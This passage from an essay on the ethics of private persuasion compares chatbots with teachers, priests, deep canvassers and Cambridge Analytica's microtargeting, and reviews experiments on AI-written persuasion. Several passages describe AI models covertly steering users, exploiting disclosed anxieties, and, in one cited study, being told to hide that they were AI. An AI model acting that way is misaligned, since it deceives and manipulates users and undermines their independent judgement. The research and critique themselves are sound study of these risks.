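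Hand also argues that a teacher cannot reliably get people to accept a contentious belief by reason alone, without some manipulation or emotional pressure. If he is right, a chatbot that won over nearly everyone it talked to about the bus tax would deserve suspicion even if everything it said were true. This test is not conclusive, because people who know little about a tax may reasonably be moved by the first good arguments they hear, whichever side those support. But a teacher following Hand's advice would also have given them the other side's arguments.

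*Against directive teaching in the moral CoI*, a reply to Hand, finds it plausible that rational persuasion is not indoctrination, but objects that Hand expects teachers to know the range of moral standards and the arguments for them far better than most do. ("CoI" stands for "community of inquiry", a way of teaching philosophy through group discussion.) This objection is weaker against a large language model, which can set out more moral arguments than most teachers could. The harder question is who decides which matters are settled. Colleagues, parents and sometimes a court oversee a teacher's judgement about this, whereas a developer may build its own judgement into a model without users knowing.

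Teachers can direct pupils openly or steer them quietly. Gregory, in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that the usual methods of directive teaching make rational persuasion problematic and perhaps self-defeating. A pupil who can tell which answer her teacher wants may accept it for that reason, however good the arguments are. The same could happen to a user who relies on a chatbot. Hand (2025), in *Revisited*, surveys the objections to his own view and continues to defend it.

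### What makes the role acceptable

A priest's influence is acceptable partly because everyone knows whose side he is on. Someone who asks a Catholic priest about divorce expects the Church's answer and can allow for it. A teacher in an ordinary state school declares no such allegiance and works under a duty of fairness. A general-purpose chatbot looks more like the teacher, since it offers help with every subject and declares no allegiance. But section 407 does not apply to it, and if its answers favour the bus tax, the woman worrying about her mother has no declared allegiance to alert her.

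Priests and teachers also train for their work, and other people decide whether they are fit to do it. Engineers speak of "training" a model too, but the company that trains it usually also decides when to release it. Models do have the advantage that testers can put them through thousands of difficult conversations before the public uses them, which nobody could do with a new priest.

A teacher who pushes a party line has a classroom of witnesses. Parents can complain to the head teacher or the governors, or go to court as Dimmock did, and a teacher guilty of serious misconduct can lose the right to teach. A confessor has no witnesses, but he belongs to a church whose other members know him and what he is supposed to teach. A chatbot's operator answers to customers, regulators and the press, but none of them can normally see the woman's chat about the bus tax.

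These roles carry duties of care as well. Teachers must not express personal beliefs in ways that exploit pupils' vulnerability, and religious advisers must not abuse their followers' trust. An adviser can breach this duty even with good intentions. Ridge describes a dying Australian woman, Mrs Quek, who gave most of her assets to her Baptist pastor. On a generous reading of the facts, he was naive and sincerely shared her belief that God had asked her to make the gifts. The court set them aside anyway. A duty of this kind suits chatbots better than most definitions of manipulation do, because nobody has to establish what the chatbot intended. The duty would have to fall on the operator, because a chatbot cannot return the money.

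A pupil also has many teachers with different views, perhaps a socialist for history and a conservative for economics. A chatbot user may instead ask a single model about both subjects and for advice about her marriage.

Finally, pupils grow up and leave school, and a good teacher spends years preparing them to disagree. Miss Skinner's claim that Miss Allcard could never leave is one of the worst facts in that case. Leaving a chatbot is far easier than leaving a convent, since the user only has to close a window. But like a convent, a chatbot has no set leaving date, and a company that depends on subscriptions has a reason to keep the user coming back.

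### Adults choose their chatbots

An operator might reply that the comparison with teachers is unfair, because adults choose to use a chatbot and children do not choose to go to school. This is a good argument against applying section 407 to everyone. Requiring the operator to balance every answer would treat adults like children. An adult who wants a chatbot that argues for socialism or for Catholicism should be able to have one, just as she can join a party or a church.

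But Miss Allcard was also an adult who had chosen to join the sisterhood, and Lindley stressed that nobody had pressed her into it. He still thought that Miss Skinner had failed to rebut the presumption. The appeal judges faulted Kekewich for giving too much weight to Miss Allcard's decision to join, when the gifts in dispute came years later. Similarly, a woman might choose a chatbot in January to help with spreadsheets and by December be asking it whether to leave her husband. Her choice in January is weak evidence of how independently she can weigh its advice in December.

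Trust can also grow quickly. Ridge describes Mrs Hartigan, who gave her family's farm to a Hare Krishna organisation in Australia. The judge found that nobody there had tried to deceive or overbear her, and that she had no prior relationship of influence with anyone in the movement. But she came to trust its two representatives while they were discussing the gift, which was enough to raise the presumption of undue influence. The judge held that they should have arranged independent advice for her.

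A choice also justifies less when the person does not know what she is choosing. Miss Allcard knew the sisterhood's vows and rules before she accepted them. The woman with the question about the bus tax can read the operator's terms of service, but she is unlikely to learn from them which way the model leans on property tax, and the developer may not know either.

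## Deep canvassing and door-to-door campaigning

A political canvasser knocks without an invitation, talks with one person while nobody is there to argue the other side, and tries to change a stranger's mind before moving on to the next house. She does this without a priest's standing or a teacher's authority. On the surface, this looks a lot like Ohralik's visit to Wanda Lou Holbert, but American courts protect canvassing, and many people who dislike political advertising admire the volunteers who do it. If private, responsive persuasion were wrong in itself, canvassing should be a clear example.

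### What a deep canvasser does

Deep canvassing is a slower kind of doorstep conversation in which the canvasser listens and exchanges stories as well as arguing. According to People's Action's *Deep Canvass Institute 2021 2023 Impact Report*, organisers at the Los Angeles LGBT Center began developing it in 2009, after supporters of same-sex marriage had lost 28 ballot votes in a row. The organisers sent volunteers to talk with people who had voted against same-sex marriage.

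Suppose a volunteer is canvassing for a proposal to give legal status to immigrants brought to the country as children. She tells the man who answers the door which group she is from and asks what he thinks of the proposal. He says immigrants take jobs. She asks why he thinks so, without correcting him or looking shocked. Then she asks about a time someone showed him compassion when he really needed it, and he describes a foreman who held his job open while he was ill. She tells him about an immigrant she knows, or about herself if she is one. She asks what he makes of these stories, hoping he will see a connection and say it aloud. She waits until after this to address his point about jobs and give her own reasons. She finishes by asking whether the conversation has changed his view.

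The political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2019) tested scripts of this kind in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. A scandal had led them to the subject.

### A retracted study and its replacement

In 2014 Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that a short conversation with one of the Center's canvassers could lastingly change people's views on gay marriage. Kalla and Broockman tried to repeat the result and found irregularities in the data. PBS reports that *Science* retracted the study in May 2015, and that LaCour denied the accusations but said he had no proof because the original data no longer existed. According to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), he did admit to falsifying some details, including some about how he collected data.

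The retraction left open whether the method worked. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested it in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people and campaigners feared a backlash. They invited 68,378 registered voters to an online survey that appeared unrelated to canvassing, and randomly assigned the 1,825 who responded to a conversation about either transgender people or recycling. They needed the recycling visits because people who open the door to strangers may differ from people who don't. Across both groups, 56 canvassers, 15 of them transgender, spoke with the 501 people who came to the door. The conversations about transgender people lasted about ten minutes and included a video giving arguments on both sides.

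Afterwards, people assigned to those conversations rated their feelings towards transgender people about 10 points warmer than the recycling group did. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians had warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference between the two groups was still there three months later. The conversations at first showed no effect on support for the anti-discrimination law, but a gap appeared once the survey included a definition of "transgender". Broockman and Kalla then showed everyone an attack advertisement from campaigns against similar laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap remained. The statistical evidence that it remained is fairly weak, but it suggests that the effect of the conversations didn't depend on people hearing nothing from the other side.

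Kalla and Broockman's later experiments involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. The table gives average effects on everyone who answered the door or phone, including people who soon ended the conversation.

| Conversation | Average length | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami: personal stories and arguments | 10 minutes | 0.16 |
| Immigration: personal stories and arguments | 11 minutes | 0.08 |
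| Immigration: arguments only | 5 minutes | 0.02 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Transgender people, four other cities: personal stories, a story on video and arguments | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 |
| The same cities: a story on video and arguments | 7.7 minutes | 0.08 |
| The same cities, by phone: personal stories and arguments | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 |

The immigration experiment is the most informative, because one group of voters got the whole conversation and another got it without the stories. The arguments alone had no measurable effect. The whole conversation had an effect that lasted at least four and a half months, through an election campaign in which President Trump repeatedly warned voters about a caravan of migrants. The conversations with stories were also twice as long, which might explain some of the difference, although longer conversations did no better in the next experiment.

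Some canvassers in that experiment, instead of swapping stories, showed a video in which a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilet until other customers stepped in. This worked about as well as adding personal stories, so the method does not seem to depend on canvassers or voters revealing anything about themselves. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, later separated three uses of stories and found support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of people in the other group.

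### Ordinary campaigning persuades far fewer people

A canvasser usually asks a voter which issue matters most to her and then explains the candidates' records on it. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments on campaign contact and advertising with nine new ones. From the earlier studies, Kalla and Broockman estimated that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about 1 voter in 800. With their own studies included, the estimate for personal contact was 0.58 percentage points, with a margin of error that easily includes zero.

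Earlier contact sometimes worked, but the effect wore off. Canvassers in Ohio in the late summer of 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points, but the gain had vanished by election day. Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day voters have already learned almost everything they care to know from the party label and months of news coverage. Campaigners do better when voters can't rely on party labels. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, the same organisation's canvassers moved support by about 11 points.

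The experiments on deep canvassing don't show that it could swing general elections, because they measured prejudice and views on policy, whereas the 49 experiments mostly measured choices between candidates. Deep canvassing can also fail. Kalla and Broockman mention a doorstep experiment on abortion that had no measurable persuasive effect. But the 49 experiments do count against the fear that being live and responsive is enough to make a persuader hard to resist. In them, a trained person could talk to a voter face to face, answer her points and have no detectable effect on her vote.

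### Why people accept a stranger at the door

In *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to overturn the conviction of Thelma Martin, a Jehovah's Witness. She had delivered invitations to a religious meeting, breaking an Ohio city's ban on knocking at doors to hand out leaflets. Writing for the majority, Justice Hugo Black conceded that callers could be a nuisance or even burglars in disguise, but said they might also be "useful members of society". He thought each householder should decide whether to receive them. A city could punish callers who ignored a warning to stay away, but could not make that decision for all its residents. Black added that poorly financed causes depended on door-to-door visits to reach people.

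The Court went further in *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), ruling that a village could not require a permit for going door to door to promote a religious or political cause. Sellers have less protection. In *Breard v. Alexandria* (1951), the Court let a Louisiana city bar uninvited callers from selling magazine subscriptions at people's homes. As in *Ohralik* and *Primus*, it mattered whether the visitor was seeking money or promoting a cause.

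These rulings explain why a city must allow canvassing, but there are also reasons to value it. One is the effort it takes. A volunteer who spends a wet Saturday going door to door, despite several rejections, gives some evidence that she believes what she says. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) similarly argue that a voter can take a human campaigner's visit as a sign of conviction and can hold her to account for what she says. However, some canvassers are paid, and even a volunteer's dedication doesn't show that she is right.

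Canvassers are also open about whose side they are on. Those in Miami named their organisation before asking for anyone's opinion, so voters could take that into account, as someone can when asking a priest about divorce. A voter can also end the conversation by closing the door. Politeness may keep her there a little longer than she would like, but she has signed no contract and owes the canvasser no fee.

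Voters canvassed by one side usually don't get a visit from the other. In the competitive races that Kalla and Broockman studied, the vast majority of voters had no other visit from anyone trying to persuade them. Opposing arguments must have reached these voters mainly through the news, advertising and people they knew. Admirers of canvassing sometimes point out that the other side can knock the next day, but an opponent's freedom to reply helps a voter less than an actual reply.

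### When friendliness is part of the script

In Kalla and Broockman's account of why stories work, people resist arguments partly because giving way feels like admitting a mistake or being pushed around. A story looks less like an attempt at persuasion and is harder to argue with, and listeners absorbed in one become less critical. A canvasser who refuses to judge them lowers their guard further. If they are right, deep canvassing works by getting round people's defences, including some that protect them from manipulation, which may worry anyone who values independent judgement.

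The organisers also chose their questions for effect. Before the immigration experiment, they spent about six weeks testing prompts on voters. One prompt asked about a time when the voter had shown compassion, but canvassers felt it gave people less understanding of immigrants' lives, so they used a different one. Ella Barrett, who helped found an organisation that trains deep canvassers, told Common Dreams that she wanted every conversation to be "intentional" and to use "evidence-based tactics". The man who talked about his foreman may think that a stranger took an interest in his life, and perhaps she did, but she would have asked him the same question either way.

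Defenders can answer that preparing for a conversation doesn't make it dishonest. Doctors learn how to break bad news, and nobody thinks their sympathy is fake because they practised it. The man's memory of his foreman is true, and it may give him a good reason to think differently about other people in need. He may also learn something from hearing about a particular immigrant, as McKenna's viewer did from the film about factory farming. Defensive people resist good arguments as well as bad ones, and the full conversations did contain arguments. The experiments can't show whether the stories changed minds directly or made people willing to listen to the rest. Broockman and Kalla think their results give campaigns a reason to return to "a personal exchange of initially opposing views" instead of only rousing people who already agree.

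This is a good defence of the Miami conversations, where canvassers were open about their cause and showed voters both sides, but a weaker one of the method in general. A group hostile to immigrants could ask the man about a time when someone took advantage of him, listen just as kindly, and then tell a story about a crime. Kalla and Broockman suggest that if both sides used the method, their effects on policy views might cancel out while people became more tolerant of their opponents. A reasonable test of any one conversation, though not one tried in the experiments, is whether the canvasser could tell the man why she wants his story without ruining the exchange.

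### How people judge an AI canvasser

Doorstep conversations are expensive and canvassers cannot reach everyone, so Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, tested a social media chatbot that addressed prejudice against transgender people. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with an AI about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations, and five weeks later prejudice was still about 2.6 points lower on a hundred-point scale. Human canvassers achieved roughly the same reduction, but they visit voters who have not agreed to it, whereas these participants had agreed to take part in an experiment.

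Jungherr and Rauchfleisch studied what people think of such conversations, regardless of whether the conversations work. In early 2026 they asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that opposed their view and wanted to talk to them. The campaigner was either a person or a chatbot, and the stated aim was either to inform or to persuade.

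On a seven-point scale, people rated contact by a chatbot a little over half a point less acceptable than contact by a person. An open aim to persuade lowered acceptability by about the same amount. The aim to persuade also added about 0.8 points to people's sense that someone was threatening their freedom to make up their own minds, while the use of AI added only 0.2 or 0.3. But AI did more than persuasive intent to make people say that campaigns should not operate this way. People therefore seem to object mainly to a machine having this conversation, rather than to how hard it pushes, which is closer to seeing a difference in kind than in degree.

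A survey can't settle whether the respondents were right to disapprove, and they were reacting to a description, not to a real chatbot. They were also no less willing to take part when the campaigner was an AI, so a campaign that only counted conversations would not notice the disapproval. In the UK, people who usually avoid talking about politics responded more favourably to the AI, relative to a human campaigner, when asked whether they would take part. Software might give them a political conversation they would otherwise never have.

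### What is left when the canvasser is software

People can still refuse to talk to a chatbot, and it can still be openly partisan if it names its sponsor before asking for their opinion. The other justifications for canvassing depend more on the canvasser being human.

When a volunteer spends an afternoon canvassing, voters learn something about the support for her cause. Once a group has paid for chatbot software, another conversation costs it very little, so a voter learns almost nothing about how many people support the cause or how much they care. But Black's point about poor causes counts in favor of chatbots. A tenants' group with six members and no money could use one to reach a whole city, much as Thelma Martin used leaflets. Low cost is therefore no objection in itself, but it removes one reason for respecting the canvasser.

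Sincerity matters more for some parts of the conversation than for others. A chatbot's accurate figures about immigration and jobs are just as accurate without conviction behind them. But a canvasser who says that her neighbour is an immigrant is giving testimony, and the listener relies on her honesty. Costello and colleagues found that attitudes changed most when the AI asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant had none, and the AI then told a concrete story about an immigrant. A chatbot has no neighbours to describe, but it can pass on a real person's account and say whose it is, as the canvassers did with their video. If it invents an account and presents it as fact, it gives the listener no reason at all in Mitchell and Douglas's sense, and that would be worse than what professional canvassers do, even if it changed more minds.

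Doorstep conversation also makes both people vulnerable. The volunteer may hear something that embarrasses her or changes her mind, and she takes it back to the campaign. When a man tells a chatbot about the illness that nearly made him lose his job, only he is vulnerable, and the operator may keep a record of what he said. He may still prefer the chatbot because nobody is there to look down on him, but it isn't the exchange between equals that people admire in canvassing.

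Human canvassers are few and don't all follow instructions. In the video experiment, canvassers who were supposed to leave out their own stories told them anyway in 19 per cent of conversations. Software could follow one script far more consistently across a whole country. If it persuaded only 1 voter in 800, the rate for ordinary campaign contact, eight million conversations would win about 10,000 votes. The true rate might be zero, and rivals could use the same software. But a campaign that relies on people for that many conversations has to find thousands who are willing to say its message to a stranger's face, and some will refuse if the message is cruel or false.

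## Cambridge Analytica and political microtargeting

A canvasser learns about a voter by talking to her. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica told political campaigns that it could infer a voter's personality before anyone contacted her, so that they could choose an advertisement to match it. This is a form of microtargeting, which means sending different prepared messages to narrow groups chosen using personal data.

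### The quiz and the voter files

Cambridge Analytica, run by Alexander Nix, belonged to a British group called SCL. Around the start of 2014 it became interested in research at the University of Cambridge that predicted people's personalities from the public Facebook pages they had "liked". Liking the pages for George W. Bush, rap music and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*, for example, could indicate a conservative and conventional personality. Aleksandr Kogan, who taught psychology at the university, set up a company to produce such scores for SCL. He was a valuable partner because he already had a Facebook app. Facebook had decided to stop apps from collecting data about their users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year.

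In the summer of 2014, Kogan's app offered Americans a few dollars to take a survey and then asked for access to their Facebook data. *Opinion of the Commission* (Phillips, 2019), which sets out the FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica, reports that half of them refused at first. The firm and Kogan then added a promise that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The app collected their Facebook user IDs anyway, each of which leads to one person's profile.

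About 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, and it also collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan used the survey answers to learn which likes went with which traits, and could then score friends who had never taken the survey. His company matched the scores to names in American voter files.

Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy and did not contest the case, so the FTC accepted its own staff's allegations as fact. But Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined computers and documents from the firm and people connected with it, and gave much the same account in a 2020 letter to Parliament. The FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for deceiving users about their control over their information. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, and Nix was barred from acting as a company director in Britain for seven years.

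### What the 2020 letter established

SCL claimed in its marketing to have "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans." The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration. The files it found included one set of consumer data with about 500 data points each for 160 million people, and personality inventories with ten each for 30 million people. The firm had analysed the data mostly with free, widely used software. Its predictions had some success with the people whose data had trained the models, but were likely much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff also doubted the predictions and worried about their bosses' public statements.

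The letter did not establish whether any campaign used Kogan's data. The ICO suspected that someone had used at least part of it in the 2016 US presidential election, and thought it had probably been collected for targeted advertising, but could not trace particular data to a particular campaign. Some of the devices the ICO seized were damaged or encrypted, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed. The ICO also did not measure whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote, which was outside the scope of a data-protection investigation.

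The ICO was firmer about Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. It found that Kogan had given Cambridge Analytica data about American voters, so nobody could have used it in the referendum, and that the firm had done little for either side. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that the press reported this as an exoneration, although informed critics had never made the allegation that the ICO's letter rejected. The letter is strong evidence against the idea that the firm had a secret technique for controlling voters, but it doesn't clear the firm of taking the data.

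### Four complaints about microtargeting

The simplest complaint is that Cambridge Analytica took people's data without their consent. The app's users had agreed because of a false promise, and their friends, whose data the app also collected, had not agreed. Collecting the data would have been just as wrong if no voter had ever seen a targeted advertisement.

The complaint about exploiting psychological traits depends more on results. Suppose a campaign picks out anxious people and sends them a frightening advertisement about crime without telling them why. Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, call sending people personality-matched messages without their awareness "arguably a manipulative tactic". The advertisement also fits Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, because its influence is hidden and exploits a vulnerability.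 If it had no effect, the attempt to manipulate people would still be disrespectful, but it wouldn't have damaged anyone's decision. Many traits are also not vulnerabilities, and an advertisement that appeals to curious people's curiosity is no more sinister than a travel poster.

Campaigns can also make different promises to different voters. A candidate for mayor might tell pensioners that she will freeze property tax and tell bus passengers that she will raise it to pay for more buses. She is deceiving at least one group, even if sorting them by postcode made neither promise more persuasive. Giving people different reasons for the same policy is much less troubling. She could tell pensioners that they may put off paying the tax and tell bus passengers about the new timetable, and defend both statements to a mixed audience.

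The remaining complaint is that opponents cannot answer messages they cannot see. If "no effect" means only that tailoring adds nothing, the advertisement may still persuade people as well as a general one would, and they change their minds without hearing a reply that a newspaper advertisement might have drawn. If it means that the advertisement persuades nobody, the lack of a reply does little harm, though reporters still can't check what the campaign is saying.

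Baiocco (2021) defends microtargeting in *Benefits of Microtargeting To Free Speech And Democracy*, written for an American free-speech group. The paper argues that microtargeting lets small or unpopular movements find sympathetic people cheaply and encourages advertisements about policy instead of ones designed mainly to grab attention. The first argument resembles Justice Black's point about poor causes and doorstep leaflets. It is a good reason to allow targeting but not to hide it, since a small movement could reach the same people even if everyone else could look up its advertisements.

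### Does tailoring a message make it more persuasive?

In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues published field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people on Facebook. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that matching advertisements to people's extraversion or openness to experience changed what they bought. These were real purchases in everyday life, which makes the result more impressive than survey answers.

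However, experiments that rely on a platform's own advertising tools have a serious weakness. Braun (2024), in *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research*, explains that platforms choose who sees an advertisement partly by its content, so viewers are not randomly assigned. If researchers test a lively advertisement against a quiet one on extraverts, the platform may show the lively one to the extraverts most likely to respond to it and the quiet one to different extraverts. The lively advertisement could then perform better because of who saw it, even if matching it to their personality had no effect, and a huge sample does not fix this.

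Changing a political view also differs from buying a product. David Rand, who worked on a later study, told MIT News that a company selling widgets soon learns whether someone bought one and can keep improving its targeting. A campaign rarely learns how a particular person voted.

In that later study, Ben Tappin, Rand and colleagues avoided the platform problem by assigning people to advertisements directly. According to MIT News, in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (2023), more than 23,000 people either watched one of many video advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or got only basic information. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which video would work best on which kind of person. They then tested it on over 5,000 participants, comparing its choices with a random video and with the video that had done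 best overall.

Choosing each person's video by one characteristic, such as party, was up to 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the best single video. This is a relative gain, so if the single video moved people by two points, targeted videos would move them by up to 3.4. Using as many as four characteristics added no further benefit. The advantage varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. Campaigns have long known which party people support, so the result gives them a reason to target but little reason to build personality profiles.

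In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tested whether political advertisements are more persuasive when they match a person's personality. They took ten real advertisements from Facebook and used a language model to estimate how much each would appeal to people who are open to new experiences. In two studies, with 440 and 804 people in Britain, participants rated the advertisements on a five-point scale and then took a personality test. The further an advertisement was from someone's own level of openness, the less persuasive they rated it, though the effect was small. In two further studies of about 800 people each, the researchers had AI rewrite advertisements to suit people with high or low openness. Matching had no clear effect when GPT-3 rewrote the advertisements, and a smaller effect with ChatGPT than with the original advertisements.

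Simchon and colleagues calculated that better matching would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of 100,000. But their simulation counted people as persuaded if they rated the advertisement above the middle of the scale. People can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds, often because they agreed with it already, so the figure is not an estimate of votes.

### Messages that AI wrote for each reader

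Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured opinions instead. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote arguments of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some people read an argument tailored to up to nine of their own details, others read one tailored to details that were not theirs, and others read a general one. A control group read nothing. The researchers told GPT-4 to hide both the tailoring and the fact that it was an AI.

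The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion, in percentage points relative to the control group.

| Issue | General message | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

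On average, the tailored messages did no better than the general ones (4.83 against 6.20, a gap that could be chance). They did worse on China and NATO. Using nine personal details worked no better than using one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may work for everybody, or that GPT-4 may have written for a stereotype, such as an older Republican, that real older Republicans found off-putting.

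These results describe models from 2023, which current models have long since overtaken. Even then the evidence was mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that personalised ChatGPT messages had more influence than general ones, in studies with 1,788 people in total. In response to criticism from Teeny and Matz, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their own experiment did not show that personalisation cannot work, and repeated that they expected others to find an advantage.

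Later studies have not settled the matter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) found that AI messages moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, but that customised messages had no demonstrable advantage over a single general one. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) again found that people rated personality-matched advertisements as more persuasive, and that a pop-up warning about the targeting made no meaningful difference.

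Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Simchon's and Carrella's teams asked people to rate the advertisements, while Hackenburg and Margetts, and Argyle's team, asked people what they thought about the issue. A message can feel more relevant without being more convincing. None of these tailored messages could respond to a reader's objection, so the results provide little evidence about personalisation in a live conversation.

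Average effects may also miss harm to particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) criticises research on digital campaigns for focusing on averages and neglecting the people campaigns target. An advertisement that discourages a few thousand people from voting could matter in a close election while barely changing the national average. A campaign can cause this harm without matching messages to personalities. It only has to choose who sees the message, and it can leave out the people most likely to report it.

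### The European Union's rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) covers political advertising online and offline, and has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to the European Commission's summary, political advertisements must be labelled as such, with information on who paid for them, how much they cost, and whether the sponsor used targeting. A public repository is supposed to store online advertisements and this information.

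The regulation also limits targeting itself. A campaign may use personal data to target political advertisements online only if the data came from the person concerned and she explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even then, nobody may profile her using sensitive data such as her religion, health or political opinions. Kogan's scores for app users' friends would fail the first condition, whatever the users had agreed to.

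The labels and the repository address the complaint about hidden messages, and the consent rule addresses the complaint about data. The regulation does not forbid candidates from making contradictory promises, but it makes those promises easier to catch. Carrella's experiment suggests that a label may do little to help readers resist an advertisement, but labels can still help journalists and rival candidates find it.

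Meta and Google responded by leaving the EU market for political advertising. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stopped accepting political advertisements there on 6 October 2025, although people and candidates could still post about politics. Its *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties".

Critics disagree about who is at fault. *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), by the ad-monitoring group Who Targets Me, argues that legislators should have required only transparency and not restricted targeting. The group says the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) accounted for only 2.75 per cent of political spending on the major platforms before the 2025 German election. The Greens spent about ten times as much. Who Targets Me thinks the loss of paid advertising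 probably helped shape the 2026 election result in the state of Saxony-Anhalt. Dachwitz (2026), in *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* ("With their ban, Meta and Google are helping the AfD"), instead blames the companies for banning political advertisements when they could have followed the rules.

The spending figures show who lost a tool, but not how many votes it was winning. Most campaign advertising seems to achieve little, so the effect on the election may have been small. The loss to public scrutiny is easier to see, because paid advertisements had a named sponsor and an entry in a public ad library, while posts that spread through recommendation systems and influencers often have neither.

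The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that a pilot version of the official repository opened for voluntary use on 12 October 2026. Its notices are to include the sponsor, the amount spent, and whether the money came from inside the EU. In November, the European Commission held a meeting, *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026), to discuss early experience with the law and make it clearer. The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026) reports that the Commission also began consulting on new election guidelines for very large platforms and search engines, with a focus on generative AI.

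### Which complaints apply to a chatbot?

The complaint about contradictory promises applies fully to a chatbot that speaks for a candidate. Such a chatbot might even contradict itself by accident, because it writes each reply afresh and could make incompatible promises to a pensioner and a bus passenger. A general-purpose chatbot makes no campaign promises, so if it makes incompatible claims to the two of them about the tax, the objection is that it has told at least one of them something false.

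The woman worried about her mother typed the details into the chat herself, so nobody harvested them from her profile. But she gave them to get an answer about a tax, and that is not consent for a bus company to use them to change her mind. The European rule reflects this difference by requiring separate consent for political advertising. It may not apply to her chat, however, since a chatbot that favours the tax without a sponsor is probably not advertising. She also told the chatbot about her mother's house and pension. Her mother did not agree to that, just as the quiz-takers' friends did not agree to Kogan's app, although the daughter at least had a good reason to mention them.

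A chatbot has less need to guess at psychological traits. Cambridge Analytica tried to infer anxiety from a list of likes, whereas the woman tells the chatbot that she is anxious and why. An operator who uses this to time an argument is doing what people feared from Cambridge Analytica, with much better information, while one who uses it to answer her question is doing what she asked. The moral difference lies in how the operator uses the information, so a reply isn't wrong just because it is personal. The weak results for tailored advertisements count against assuming that any personal detail gives a persuader great power, though they don't show that exploiting her anxiety would fail.

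The complaint that opponents cannot see or answer the message is stronger when the persuasion happens in a one-to-one conversation. A campaign that microtargets usually chooses from a stock of finished advertisements, as Tappin's model chose from a set of videos. An archive can hold these advertisements, and a rival who finds one there can buy space to reply to the same group. The messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment were harder to check because GPT-4 wrote thousands of separate ones, though an archive could still hold them all. A rival who managed to read the woman's chat could not buy space in it to reply.

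An archive of chats would also have to include her messages, because a reply about putting off payment makes little sense without the question about her mother. Publishing it would let the bus tax's opponents check what the chatbot said, but it would expose more of her private life than Kogan's app collected. Auditors can avoid this by asking the chatbot their own questions, although they would then learn how it tends to answer and not what it told her.

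## AI dialogues about conspiracy theories and the claim that conversation respects autonomy

In 2024 three researchers used a chatbot to argue with people who believed conspiracy theories, whom many psychologists thought evidence could not persuade. Each person explained a belief in her own words, so the chatbot could respond to her actual reasons for holding it. Among examples of private AI persuasion, this one best supports the claim that conversation respects people's autonomy.

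### Answering people's own reasons

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into a short statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then gave the model the person's reasons and rating, and told it to "very effectively persuade" the person that the theory was wrong. The person and the model exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group of other believers chatted with the model about something unrelated.

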